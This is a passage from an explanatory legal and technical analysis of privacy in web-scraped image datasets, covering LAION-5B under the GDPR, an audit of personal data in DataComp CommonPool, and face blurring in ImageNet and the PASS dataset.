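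LAION's answer to Kneschke, that it has only links, is weaker under data protection law. LAION downloaded the pictures, and downloading and analysing personal data counts as processing even if the files are deleted a moment later. The list itself can also be personal data, most obviously where a caption names the person in the picture. A list of captioned links is similar to a search index, and in *Google Spain* (2014) the Court of Justice held that the operator of a search engine is responsible for the personal data it indexes, even though other people published the pages.

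The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. LAION chose the source, the filter and the form of publication, so it is almost certainly the controller for making and publishing the list. A company that downloads the list and trains a model is the controller for its own processing. The EDPB says the scraper is not, in principle, responsible for this reuse unless the two planned the processing together.

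The EDPB's guidelines do not fit LAION perfectly because they leave out data brokers who scrape data, hold it for others and do not intend to train models themselves. LAION resembles such a broker, although its researchers have also trained models. The EDPB says data protection law still applies to situations outside the guidelines. The guidelines are also a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026.

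Because LAION is established in the EU, the GDPR applies to its processing wherever the people in the pictures live. A child in Brazil has the same rights against LAION as a child in Hamburg, even if enforcing them from Brazil is harder.

### Which legal basis could serve

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data. Three of them (a contract with the person, a legal obligation, and someone's vital interests) clearly do not apply to a collection of pictures from the web. That leaves consent, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests.

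The EDPB considers consent "most probably" unavailable to scrapers, who have no contact with the people concerned. Posting something on an open web page is not consent to having one's data scraped, and neither is a website's lack of a robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which pages to avoid.

A public university might rely on its task of doing research in the public interest to process personal data, but that task must have a basis in EU or national law. A private association cannot give itself such a task. The Hamburg judges called LAION a research organisation for the purposes of copyright, which does not settle whether it has such a task under data protection law.

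Private developers therefore usually rely on legitimate interests. In December 2024 the EDPB set out how this works for AI in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested. The controller must meet three conditions:

- The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot and detecting fraud, and open research on image models would probably qualify too.
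- The processing is necessary, so no less intrusive method would work equally well.
- The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the controller's interest.

The second condition is already hard for such an indiscriminate collection to meet. For example, a model can learn what a birthday cake looks like without the name of the child blowing out the candles. The EDPB's draft guidelines recommend setting precise criteria before scraping, leaving out sites used mainly by minors, and respecting robots.txt files and similar barriers. They do not forbid very large datasets, as long as the controller leaves out personal data not needed to train the model.

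For the third condition, the controller has to consider how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns and what they could reasonably expect. The GDPR gives particular weight to the interests of children.

### The children's photographs

In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photographs of children from at least ten Brazilian states in LAION-5B. A month later it reported finding 190 more, of children from every Australian state and territory. For the Brazilian report it reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than about 5,850 entries. The sample was not random, so nobody can calculate a total from it, but there must be many more such pictures.

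Some entries also revealed where to find the child. One picture showed two boys, aged three and four, in front of a mural, and the caption gave their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. Other pictures came from family blogs and from videos that few people had watched. The owner of one video had set it to "unlisted" to keep it out of YouTube's search results.

These parents had made the pictures technically public, but a parent who shares a video by private link would hardly expect it to end up in a training set. Under the EDPB's criteria, the balance seems clearly against LAION for entries like these. LAION could make a better case for pictures of unnamed adults in a crowd, particularly if it had first removed the more sensitive material.

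LAION promised Human Rights Watch that it would remove the pictures. It disputed that models trained on the dataset could reproduce personal data verbatim. It also said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photographs off the internet, and that doing so was the most effective protection.

The claim about reproduction is too strong. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered about a hundred near-copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, including a portrait of a named woman. But they searched the 350,000 most duplicated images, so a family snapshot that appears once is much less likely to be reproduced. Models can also learn from such a snapshot without reproducing it.

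LAION is right that deleting a picture at its source stops later users of the list from downloading it there. But the argument is much less convincing as a way to divide responsibility. A three-year-old cannot search a list of billions of links, and a parent who does not know about the list has no reason to search it. The GDPR makes the controller responsible for justifying the processing.

An unlawful dataset can also cause problems for developers who later build on it. In Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant. It also said that companies deploying someone else's model should appropriately check whether its developer processed personal data unlawfully.

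### Whether every photo of a face is biometric data

Machine-learning papers sometimes offer a simpler rule, which is wrong for three reasons. Andrews and colleagues, who count every image of a face as biometric data, cite Article 4(11) of the GDPR to claim that using such an image requires the consent of the person shown. If that were true, using nearly any picture of a person in LAION-5B without consent would be unlawful, and a curator would not need to consider the other legal bases.

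Article 4(11) defines valid consent but does not specify when a controller needs it, and it does not mention faces. Article 4(14) gives facial images as an example of biometric data, which may be the source of the confusion, but only when they result from technical processing. According to Recital 51, part of the explanatory text before the articles, the processing of photographs "should not systematically be considered" processing of special categories of data. Photographs become biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow a person to be uniquely identified or authenticated.

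Consent is also only one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the same paper, but note that consent is widely preferred.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely. It allows ten exceptions, including explicit consent. A private company that wants to build a face recognition system from strangers' pictures will rarely qualify for any of the others, so it will usually need those people's explicit consent.

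A more accurate version would be that a photo of an identifiable person is personal data and needs a legal basis, which may or may not be consent. If someone computes a face template from the photo in order to identify the person, Article 9 applies as well. (The Illinois act comes closer to the rule in the paper, but even that act excludes photographs.)

LAION used CLIP, a model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers so that software can compare them, to check whether captions fitted their pictures. This was probably not biometric processing under Article 9, because LAION was not trying to identify the people in the pictures. But it also published a search index based on those numbers, which people can use to find similar pictures. Someone who used the index to find more photographs of a particular stranger would come much closer to what Article 9 prohibits.

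### A patient's photograph and data "manifestly made public"

Special categories of data include information about health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used for identification. A controller needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9 to process them.

In September 2022 Ars Technica reported that an artist who uses the name Lapine had found photographs of her face in LAION-5B. Her doctor had taken them in 2013 as part of her treatment for a genetic condition, and she had signed a form that allowed their use only in her medical file. The doctor died in 2018, and Lapine did not know how the pictures had reached the web. The reporter found thousands of similar patient photographs in the dataset. A LAION engineer responded that the best way to remove an image from the internet was to ask the website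 hosting it to take it down, since LAION hosted none of the images.

One exception in Article 9 covers data that is "manifestly made public by the data subject". Lapine did not publish her clinical photographs, so the exception cannot apply to them, even though anyone could open them. Nor does it apply when a photographer posts a picture of a friend at a religious ceremony. It might apply to a patient who deliberately posts a hospital selfie publicly. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about Facebook, that the person must have explicitly chosen to make the data accessible to the general public. Even then, the controller needs a legal basis under Article 6. American privacy laws often exempt publicly available information much more broadly.

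A strict reading of Article 9 would make large-scale scraping almost impossible, because no scraper can avoid every picture that reveals something about someone's health or religion. But in *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to search engine operators within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". According to the EDPB, this reasoning can also be relevant to scrapers that collect sensitive data incidentally, when only a residue remains. The scraper must have taken measures to prevent the collection and spread of such data, and must assess each case separately.

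LAION would struggle to meet that condition for Lapine's pictures. It published scores estimating whether an image was pornographic or had a watermark, but neither would identify a clinical photograph of a face. Thousands of patient photographs also seem too many to call a residue, although they are a tiny share of 5.85 billion entries.

### Notice, objection and the exceptions for research

Under the GDPR, controllers who get personal data from a source other than the person it describes must normally tell that person within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In the EDPB's examples, a developer who collects 20 years of posts by millions of people, without direct identifiers, may publish a general notice instead, but one who collects recent posts by 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, must write to each of them.

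LAION is closer to the first developer. But the EDPB's example assumes that the developer has excluded pages where people are directly identifiable, which LAION had not done for the boys in Perth. The EDPB also considers it good practice to publish the addresses of scraped pages in a searchable form. An open list of links does this unusually well. It enabled both Lapine and Human Rights Watch to find the pictures, but it also lets strangers find them. Companies that keep their training data secret avoid that problem, but the people in the data can't check it.

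When a controller relies on legitimate interests, people may object on grounds relating to their own situation. The controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override theirs. People can also ask for their data to be erased if the controller had no valid legal basis. LAION offers a form for such requests and says it will remove verified entries from the repositories it controls. The GDPR also expects controllers who erase data they had made public to take reasonable steps to inform others who are using it. Those steps may not reach many people if anyone could download the file anonymously.

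The GDPR relaxes several of these rules for scientific research, provided that the researchers have safeguards such as collecting no more data than they need:

| Ordinary rule | What changes for research | How far this helps LAION |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse for an incompatible purpose | Later research counts as compatible | It may help, but LAION still has to show a legal basis |
| No storage for longer than necessary | Researchers may keep data longer | It helps with storage, but not with publication |
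| Erasure on valid request | Researchers may refuse if erasure would seriously impair the research | Hardly, because one entry in billions makes no difference |
| Right to object | Researchers may refuse if a public-interest task requires the processing | Doubtful for a private association |
| No processing of special categories | EU or national law may allow it for research | German law does, if the research interest substantially outweighs the person's |

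Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which governs research, also bars researchers from publishing personal data unless the person has consented or publication is indispensable for presenting findings about events of contemporary history. This seems a serious obstacle for a dataset meant to be public. A laboratory that kept the list to itself, or gave vetted researchers access under strict terms, would have a much better argument.

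### The 2024 re-release

LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. On 30 August 2024 LAION released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION had worked with child-protection organisations to compare the dataset's entries with lists of known abuse material, and had removed 2,236 links. Anyone with an older copy could compare it with the new version and delete the same entries.

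This was a real improvement, but it was possible only because the organisations already had records of the illegal images. No such record exists for a snapshot at a preschool or a photograph from a medical file. Someone has to find and report each one, or the curator has to filter images by their content or captions. An audit of a later dataset, DataComp CommonPool, found that such filters miss a great deal. The re-release also could not change models that developers had already trained, and the EDPB notes that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

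### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers may soon settle part of the argument about legal bases. The Commission's proposal on the definition of personal data is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to reduce companies' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states' negotiating position dates from 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

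Their text would add an article to the GDPR confirming that developers may rely on legitimate interests, rather than consent, to process personal data for building and operating AI (KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026)). Many developers already do this, but its legality is disputed. The Omnibus proposals would also create an explicit legal basis for leftover special-category data, subject to robust safeguards. *Caught in the web*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, suggests that the EDPB's scraping guidelines could serve as a model for those safeguards.

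The campaign group noyb calls the member states' position "digital expropriation" and says it creates massive loopholes for AI (noyb's *AI* (2026)). This is fair in that the change would make it harder to argue that developers must ask for consent first. But the new article would refer to the existing provision on legitimate interests, which still requires developers to show that the processing is necessary and to weigh it against people's rights. A list with the names and preschool of two small boys could fail that test under the new text too.

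None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027 and will then have to negotiate with the member states and the Commission. Until they agree, the current GDPR, including its strict rules on special categories of data, still applies to LAION and the companies that use its list.

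## DataComp CommonPool: what an audit found after filtering and blurring

CommonPool is a successor to LAION-5B. It has 12.8 billion links to pictures and their captions, more than twice as many as LAION-5B. Several of its curators came from LAION, and they added face-blurring software, a safeguard that LAION-5B lacked. In April 2025, two years after the release, Hong and colleagues downloaded a thousandth of the dataset. They found passports, credit cards, résumés and many faces that the software had missed.

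### How the curators built and cleaned it

CommonPool is the collection of captioned pictures used in DataComp, a contest in designing training data. The organisers fix the training code and contestants choose which pictures to train on, so the contest needed a very large, lightly selected pool. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) describe making it from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of the web. They extracted about 88 billion pairs of links and captions from snapshots taken between 2014 and 2022, tried to download 40 billion of the pictures and succeeded with 16.8 billion.

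Two filters then removed about 19% of the pairs. One scored captions for obscenity, threats, insults and similar content, and the other checked for sexually explicit images. Neither checked for personal information, so a photograph of a passport would pass both. The curators also removed near-copies of the contest's test images, then drew 12.8 billion pairs at random from the rest.

To protect the people in the pictures, the curators ran SCRFD, a face detector that draws a box around each face it finds. They publish the coordinates of these boxes with the links to the pictures. Users download the pictures from their original websites with DataComp's script, which blurs the boxed areas by default. People who object to being in the dataset can use a search and removal tool from Spawning, a company that works with Hugging Face, the platform that hosts the list. They can also send a request through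 LAION's form.

In CommonPool's datasheet, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's contents and origins, the curators acknowledged that the dataset was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data despite the filtering and blurring. They had not notified the people shown in it. They had not sought a formal ethics review, citing LAION's view that its own dataset needed none because the pictures were public.

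### What the licence tells a company

DataComp releases the links, captions and metadata under CC BY 4.0 and adds that the individual images "are under their own copyrights". A company may therefore copy, alter and sell the list, including the face coordinates, as long as it credits the curators. The licence does not cover copying the pictures themselves. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* points out that fair use can be an issue for each individual image in such a collection. A company will not examine 12.8 billion pictures one by one, so in practice it has to rely on a copyright exception for all of them.

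Even for the captions, the licence gives users fewer rights than it appears to, because website owners wrote them and the curators can license only rights they hold. Under the terms, users also assume all risks, including liability for downloading and storing the images.

As with any CC BY 4.0 release, the licence gives no permission on behalf of the people shown. It also doesn't include the curators' wishes about use. In the datasheet, they describe CommonPool as a research artifact, call it "incredibly irresponsible" to deploy products built on it, and say they do not condone surveillance or military uses. A company could deploy such products, including for surveillance or military purposes, without breaching the licence, because CC BY allows commercial use and the warnings are in a separate document.

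Hong and colleagues recommend licences that restrict how people use a dataset, though they admit that enforcement is an open question. A company could also easily avoid such a licence by extracting the same links from Common Crawl.

By the time of the audit, Hugging Face had counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets. Downloads don't measure the number of users, and few companies disclose what they train on, but some people who reported problems on the project's website said they were downloading the data for a company.

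### How the audit worked

Hong and colleagues used the default settings to download the smallest official version of CommonPool, a random selection of 12.8 million entries. Much of the personal information on the web is in images, such as pictures of cards or scanned letters, so they first ran text-recognition software on the images. They chose the best of four programs they had compared on 100 images, but it found only 68% of the words.

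They then searched the captions and the recognised text with keywords and with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects names, card numbers and other personal details. Presidio raised many false alarms, for example by mistaking random digits for account numbers, so the team used it only to flag entries and counted those they had confirmed by eye.

The researchers searched for résumés using keywords such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,770 entries, of which 3,634 still downloaded. They discarded pictures that were illegible, fake or not résumés, which left 805. They then looked for each person online, usually on LinkedIn, and kept the 168 résumés for which at least three details matched, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year.

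Since the sample is a thousandth of the dataset, the 168 résumés found in it suggest about 168,000 in the whole. The team calculated a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000, which allows for chance in the sampling. They had widened the interval because they were making several estimates at once. They report the lower end, as "at least 136,000".

The ethics board ruled that the audit, including its searches for named job-seekers on LinkedIn, was not human-subjects research. The researchers still kept the images on a secure server and changed details in their published examples so that readers could not trace the people.

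### What it found

| Type of information | Confirmed by the team | Estimate for all of CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment documents | Credit cards, driver's licences, Social Security numbers, passports and birth certificates | None |
| Résumés of people with a public online presence | 168 in 12.8 million entries | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Pictures of real people in which the detector found no face | 854 in 100,000 pictures | 100 to 119 million |
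| Full names together with religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation | 142 in 12.8 million entries | None |
| Exact coordinates in a photo's hidden data | 28.6% of 5,000 location-tagged pictures | None |

Some of the credit cards showed the holder's name, the full number and the security code. One caption gave the full name and medical condition of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed. The résumés listed home addresses, disabilities and criminal records. Some also exposed other people's information, such as referees' details and the dates of birth of applicants' children.

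The coordinates come from Exif tags, which cameras and phones write into picture files and which many people do not know they are sharing. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location tag. If 28.6% of those tags are exact, the sample alone reveals the exact locations of about 29,000 pictures. Around 6% of the pictures with exact locations also included a full name, typically in the field for the artist or the camera's owner. The name is probably the photographer's, not that of the person shown, but in a family snapshot the coordinates may point to the home they share.

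By April 2025, 21.4% of the pictures in the sample could no longer be downloaded, most often because the link was dead. In 19.0% of the failures, the website refused access. These refusals affected about 4.1% of the whole sample, or roughly 520,000 pictures. Some of these pictures still opened in an ordinary browser, so the websites had apparently recognised the download script and blocked it.

Hong and colleagues interpret such a refusal as an explicit rejection of consent. It shows that the site host did not want this program on its pages, but the host may have been concerned about traffic costs or copyright, and it cannot speak for the people in the pictures. Whatever the host's reason, the links and captions remain on the list.

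The curators say in the datasheet that they respect robots.txt files. The audit found this only partly true. Common Crawl followed those files when it visited the sites, but many sites added restrictions on AI later. The download script checks each image for a "do not crawl" tag and ignores the site's robots.txt file.

### What the sample can and cannot show

One legible credit card proves that the filters let credit cards through. For common items, a random sample of this size gives a good estimate of the total. The résumé figure is probably too low, because the software missed words, the keywords were mostly English and the team excluded anyone without a matching public profile. If all 805 legible résumés belonged to real people, the total would be around 805,000. These are counts of pictures, though, and some people appear more than once. Of the 168 résumés, 20 had copies on several image-hosting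 sites.

Hong and colleagues reached their figure for faces, 109 million pictures, by scaling up from a sample of 100,000 to all 12.8 billion entries, including those whose links have died. The sampled pictures probably all came from working links, because a detector needs a picture to examine. If so, someone downloading CommonPool in April 2025 would have received about 86 million such pictures.

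The auditors could rarely tell how a document had reached the web. A picture of a driver's licence may come from a data breach, a careless owner or a stranger who copied it. The Wayback Machine, which archives old web pages, had records for only 70 of the 168 résumés. The auditors traced one military document with a Social Security number to a social media account in the same person's name. But CommonPool's copy came from another site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

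### Why blurring failed

Before the release, the curators tested the face detector SCRFD on 3,293 pictures. Its recall was 90.53%, meaning that it found all the clearly visible faces in about nine out of ten pictures that had any. The recall of Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, was 93.75%. The curators were right to care more about recall than about false alarms, since blurring an object by mistake harms nobody.

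But a recall of 90.53% leaves many faces undetected in a dataset this large. SCRFD found a face in about a quarter of the pictures that the auditors checked. After a rough correction for its errors, about a fifth of CommonPool's pictures should contain faces. Missing at least one face in 9.5% of those would affect around 250 million pictures. The curators could have made this calculation in 2023. The audit's figure is lower because it covers only pictures in which SCRFD found no face and Rekognition found at least one.

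To save computing power, the curators had shrunk each picture to 224 by 224 pixels before running the detector, which probably explains many of the misses. Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20. They also tended to be in darker pictures and to belong to younger people, though the ages are Rekognition's estimates, which are unreliable. The curators had checked for bias on FairFace and found no problem, but every picture in that test had a face in the middle.

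The count of 100 million unblurred faces overstates the problem, because it includes faces only 20 pixels wide, which are hard to recognise. But the auditors also found many high-quality pictures. Of the 854 pictures, 52 came with a name and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. At that rate, CommonPool would contain about six million pictures of young children with unblurred faces.

A curator could discard pictures with faces instead of blurring them. *Multimodal C4* (2023) introduced another web dataset, with a version that leaves out pictures in which faces were detected. A fast classifier removed about a third of the pictures to catch 95% of those in which a stronger detector found a face. The team then inspected 912 of the remaining pictures and found a mostly uncovered face in 23, though about half of these faces were too small or blurred to make out. This seems safer than CommonPool's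 method, but it discards many harmless pictures and still misses some faces.

CommonPool's face blurring would have two other problems even with a perfect detector. Users can turn it off in the settings, because the original pictures are still on the web. The published boxes, meant for hiding faces, can also be used to locate and crop them. The curators could have kept the boxes private only by blurring the pictures themselves and distributing the copies, which would have made their copyright position much weaker.

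Blurring also leaves the caption unchanged. Of the 142 entries that linked a full name to someone's religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation, 139 showed a face. SCRFD had detected faces in 119 of them, but their captions still give the name and the sensitive detail.

### Opting out of a list of links

People who want an entry removed first have to know it exists, as with IBM's opt-out, and then find it among 12.8 billion. The curators ask anyone using LAION's form for the entry's identification number, which few people outside machine learning would know how to find.

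LAION's *Questions, answered* also says that a name in a caption is personal data only if the picture shows the person or other identifying data accompanies the name. The EDPB's draft guidelines take a broader view of names. A successful removal request removes one link from future copies of the list, but the same picture may still appear under another address.

An opt-out is also not informed consent, because it treats silence as agreement when most people who stay silent have never heard of the dataset. Curators can fairly reply that nobody could write to everyone in billions of pictures, and that a removal service is better than none. Such a service did help some of the people in LAION-5B. But it handles complaints, and curators should not describe it as consent.

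Publishing links also limits what a curator can repair. In *Responsible Dataset Creation and Governance*, Spawning, the company behind the opt-out tool, presents a dataset of public-domain pictures that it hosts itself. If a user reports a picture, Spawning can replace it with a similar one. It argues that curators of copyrighted pictures can't do this, because hosting them would infringe copyright. Copyright therefore pushes curators towards publishing lists of links, which give them the least control. Public-domain status doesn't show that the people in the pictures agreed to be included either, but a curator who hosts the pictures can remove them.

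People who find themselves in CommonPool may want to know which companies trained on it. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A summary may name a source and a collection period, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The AI company xAI is trying to block enforcement of the law against itself, and the federal appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November 2026. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that such laws, including the EU's, leave the practices and reasoning behind datasets hidden. A job-seeker could learn from a summary that a company had used CommonPool, but probably not whether it had kept their résumé.

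### "Publicly available" information in California and Oregon

The privacy laws of California and Oregon define personal information broadly, as the GDPR does, but they exempt "publicly available" information, which the GDPR does not. If the exemption applies, people have no right under these laws to see the information or have it deleted.

California's law covers only for-profit businesses that meet certain criteria, such as annual revenue above about $25 million. Oregon's has no revenue threshold and also covers non-profits, but generally only organisations that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents. California's law probably doesn't cover the researchers who compiled CommonPool, but it would cover a large technology company that trains on it.

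In both states, "publicly available" is narrower than "on the internet". It covers government records, widely distributed media, and information that an organisation reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. California excludes information that the person restricted to a particular audience and biometric information that a business collected without the person's knowledge.

Hong and colleagues argue that the exemption cannot cover CommonPool as a whole. A scraper collects everything it can reach without determining who posted a picture or why, so its operator has no reasonable basis for assuming that the people pictured made it public. They interpret "widely distributed media" as journalism and similar publications, because otherwise almost any web page would qualify. Some of the pictures may also never have been open to everyone. One website, the source of about 0.4% of the sample,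 now requires a login, though nobody can tell whether it did when the curators collected the links.

A company could answer that the lack of a login on a page is good evidence that someone meant the public to see it. Neither exemption, as the paper quotes it, requires the person to have foreseen AI training. Many of the pictures come from news sites, and some people post their résumés hoping strangers will read them. Hong and colleagues concede that California's exemption could cover "large swathes" of the dataset. They also want state legislatures to exclude indiscriminate scraping from the exemption, which suggests that the present wording doesn't clearly exclude it.

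The auditors' argument about children also has a gap. Oregon requires consent for processing sensitive data, which includes any personal data of a known child, and they say this holds wherever the data came from. But by their own account, the Oregon law does not count publicly available information as personal data, so the consent rule does not apply to a child's details that are publicly available in the legal sense.

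The exemption has to be applied item by item, because no single answer is right for the whole dataset. A news photograph of a senator is almost certainly exempt, but an image of a credit card with its security code is not, since nobody could reasonably believe that the cardholder meant to publish it. A picture posted by a friend is doubtful, because the person shown did not make it public. A company with a copy of CommonPool has all three kinds of image and no practical way to sort them. Since the company is the one claiming the exemption, its inability to sort them should count against it.

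### A résumé outside the job market

The legal argument draws on contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's idea that information should follow the norms of the setting in which it was first shared. A job-seeker gives an address and a work history to anyone who might hire them. A high-school student in the audit had told a news site about attending a queer event and supplied a photograph for the article. Both chose to reach strangers, so the information was not secret. But an employer reads a résumé to consider the applicant, and readers of the article learn about the student in the student's own words. In CommonPool, the same facts become labelled examples among billions, which developers can use for any purpose they choose.

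The theory explains well why people feel wronged by a use of something they posted themselves, but it is less helpful when the norms of a setting are unclear. For example, search engines have copied and indexed web pages for decades, and most people who publish a page now want that. A developer could claim that AI training is the next use of this kind. The comparison is weak for many of these pictures because a search engine sends readers back to the page, where they see the context, and the owner can still change or delete that page. The comparison also fails because most of the résumés with a dated record went online before 2022, when few people could have expected generative AI to use them.

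### From the dataset into a model

Training adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs fit the examples. The model usually blends features from many pictures, but if one picture is repeated often enough in training, the model can store something close to a copy. A person who types in the original caption may then get the picture back, as Carlini and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion. Developers have known about this since at least June 2022, when OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* included a section on preventing "image regurgitation".

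Hong and colleagues cite several later results. In 2023, researchers extracted memorised text from ChatGPT, including personal information. In 2024, others found that fine-tuning an image generator (training it further on a smaller set) can make it leak more of its original training pictures, even without the captions. Borkar and colleagues reported in 2025 that removing some personal information from a language model's training data can cause the model to memorise some of what is left. If that also holds for models trained on pictures, a partial clean-up could protect some people while putting others at greater risk.

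CommonPool's curators removed repeated pairs of links and captions but kept identical pictures with different links. A résumé that several image-hosting sites have copied can therefore appear several times, which makes a model more likely to memorise it.

The audit examined the data and did not test whether any model reproduces the documents in it. The DataComp curators trained CLIP models, which do not generate images and so cannot reproduce a passport. These models may still learn to connect a face with a name, as similar models do for celebrities. Because of the blurring, the curators did not expect image generators trained on CommonPool to produce recognisable faces. This is plausible for the tiny faces that the detector missed, but less so for the larger ones it missed, and it does not apply if a developer switched the blurring off.

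Developers can block a trained model's outputs when they resemble personal data, or try to make the model forget particular examples, which is called machine unlearning. Hong and colleagues prefer to deal with the problem in the dataset, because a widely used dataset can expose every model trained on it to the same passport or résumé.

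## ImageNet and PASS: blurring people or leaving them out

Researchers assembled ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled web pictures, to train and test software that recognises objects. Many of the pictures also show people who happened to be near the object. Software can recognise a beer bottle without anyone's face, so curators of object datasets have options that the makers of MegaFace did not. In 2021 ImageNet's creators blurred the faces in its best-known part, and researchers at Oxford released PASS, a dataset of photographs meant to contain no people.

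### People in pictures of other things

ImageNet's creators built it as a benchmark for object recognition "at a time when it barely worked", according to ImageNet (2021). They took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Most papers use a subset made for a competition, with 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training pictures, and call it ImageNet. Only three of those categories are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But people also appear in pictures from other categories, such as barber chair, husky and military uniform.

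Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, listed ImageNet and five other large image collections that contain people, and reported that none of the pictures in them were taken with consent. They then ran face-analysis software on ImageNet's competition subset. It found people in 83,436 pictures and counted between 101,070 and 132,201 people, depending on the program.

Prabhu and Birhane also checked the most sexualised categories by hand, such as bikini and miniskirt. They found 62 pictures that were pornographic, exposed someone's private parts, or were taken by voyeurs on beaches or up skirts. They easily identified people in such categories with reverse image search engines, which find other copies of a picture or other pictures of the same face. Most were women, and they included teachers, medical professionals and professors. Prabhu and Birhane alerted the curators but published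 no further details because they feared drawing more attention to the pictures.

VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact* reports that their audit also covered 80 Million Tiny Images, an older dataset with racist and sexist labels, which MIT then withdrew. For datasets that stay in use, the auditors suggested that curators could replace the pictures with new ones of people who had agreed and been paid, blur faces, or train on synthetic images. Paying for new pictures might mean that only institutions with enough money could create datasets, and that the people pictured would mostly be those who need the money.

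### Blurring half a million faces

Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, tested whether curators could blur or cover every face in the competition subset without making it less useful. They first ran Amazon's Rekognition on all 1,431,093 pictures, including those reserved for testing. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then corrected the boxes drawn around faces and added missing ones. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, or 17% of the total. Prabhu and Birhane's earlier count was probably much too low, because their software had found people in only about a third as many pictures.

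The share of pictures with a face ranged from 97.5% for bridegrooms to 0.1% for rock beauties, a kind of saltwater fish. It was 59% for clothing and 48% for musical instruments.

The manual check helped most with crowds. In 500 pictures from the ten categories with the most faces, the detector missed 43 faces, and 19 remained undetected after the workers' check. Adding a manual check is more careful than CommonPool's automatic blurring, but paying workers to look at 12.8 billion pictures would be too expensive.

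The team then trained 15 neural networks on each of three versions of the dataset: the original, one with blurred faces and one with a grey box over each face. The competition counts an answer as correct if the right category is among a network's five best guesses. By that measure, blurring reduced accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points and grey boxes by 0.7. When only the first guess counted, the average loss was 0.7 points for blurring and 0.9 for grey boxes, and the largest loss was 1.2.

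Accuracy fell much more for things that people wear on their faces or hold up to them. By the five-guess measure, blurring lowered accuracy by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. A developer who wants software to check whether factory workers are wearing masks should not train it on blurred faces.

Developers also use ImageNet for pretraining, in which a network learns general visual skills from a large dataset before learning its real task from a smaller one. After this second stage, networks pretrained on blurred pictures were as good at detecting people as networks pretrained on the originals. Yang and colleagues also tested a task that depends entirely on faces, recognising features such as smiles and glasses. Six of the eight networks did at least as well after pretraining on blurred faces, although one, AlexNet, lost almost five points. Blurring may have mattered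 so little because the networks learned from unblurred faces in the second stage.

Birhane said the study left her and Prabhu "disappointed and flummoxed" because it resembled their own work, according to AI Business' *Researchers blur faces in seminal ImageNet dataset; object recognition algorithms maintain accuracy*. She called it part of a pattern of erasing Black women's work. The version that Yang and colleagues published at a conference in 2022 credits the pair with suggesting face obfuscation.

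### Why a blurred person may still be identifiable

Yang and colleagues warn that hiding faces gives no formal guarantee of privacy, and that people may wrongly assume it does. Height, clothing, companions and surroundings remain visible, so a musician in a band uniform, for example, will still be recognisable to anyone who knows the band.

Blurring also leaves some identifying information in the face itself. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) describes neural networks that could pick the right person out of 40 more than half the time after YouTube's software had blurred the faces. A random guess would be right 2.5% of the time. However, choosing among 40 known people is far easier than naming a stranger in ImageNet. Covering the face with a grey box would also defeat this method, because none of the face would remain in the image.

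If a grey box covers someone's face, a reverse image search may still find the original picture on the web, because the rest of the image is unchanged. The original may be on a page with the person's name. In *PASS*, Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021) conclude that a blurred picture is still personal data under the GDPR if someone can recognise the person from the context. That fits the legal definition, which includes indirect identification. A curator who blurs faces therefore still needs a legal basis, though the blurring should make it easier to argue that the curator's interests outweigh those of the people shown.

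Blurring stops people who browse the dataset from seeing the faces and makes the pictures much less useful for building a face recognition system. It cannot change the unblurred copies that researchers downloaded before 2021.

### How the Oxford team built PASS

PASS stands for "Pictures without humAns for Self-Supervision". The team took its pictures from YFCC100M, the Flickr list that MegaFace and Diversity in Faces had also used. It chose this over deleting the people from ImageNet because it also wanted to avoid ImageNet's labels and the biases of the search engines that had supplied its images.

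| Step | Pictures left |
|---|---|
| Start with YFCC100M | About 100 million |
| Keep only those under CC BY | 17 million |
| Remove corrupted files and pictures of a single colour | 10 million |
| Remove pictures in which software detects a face or a person | 6 million |
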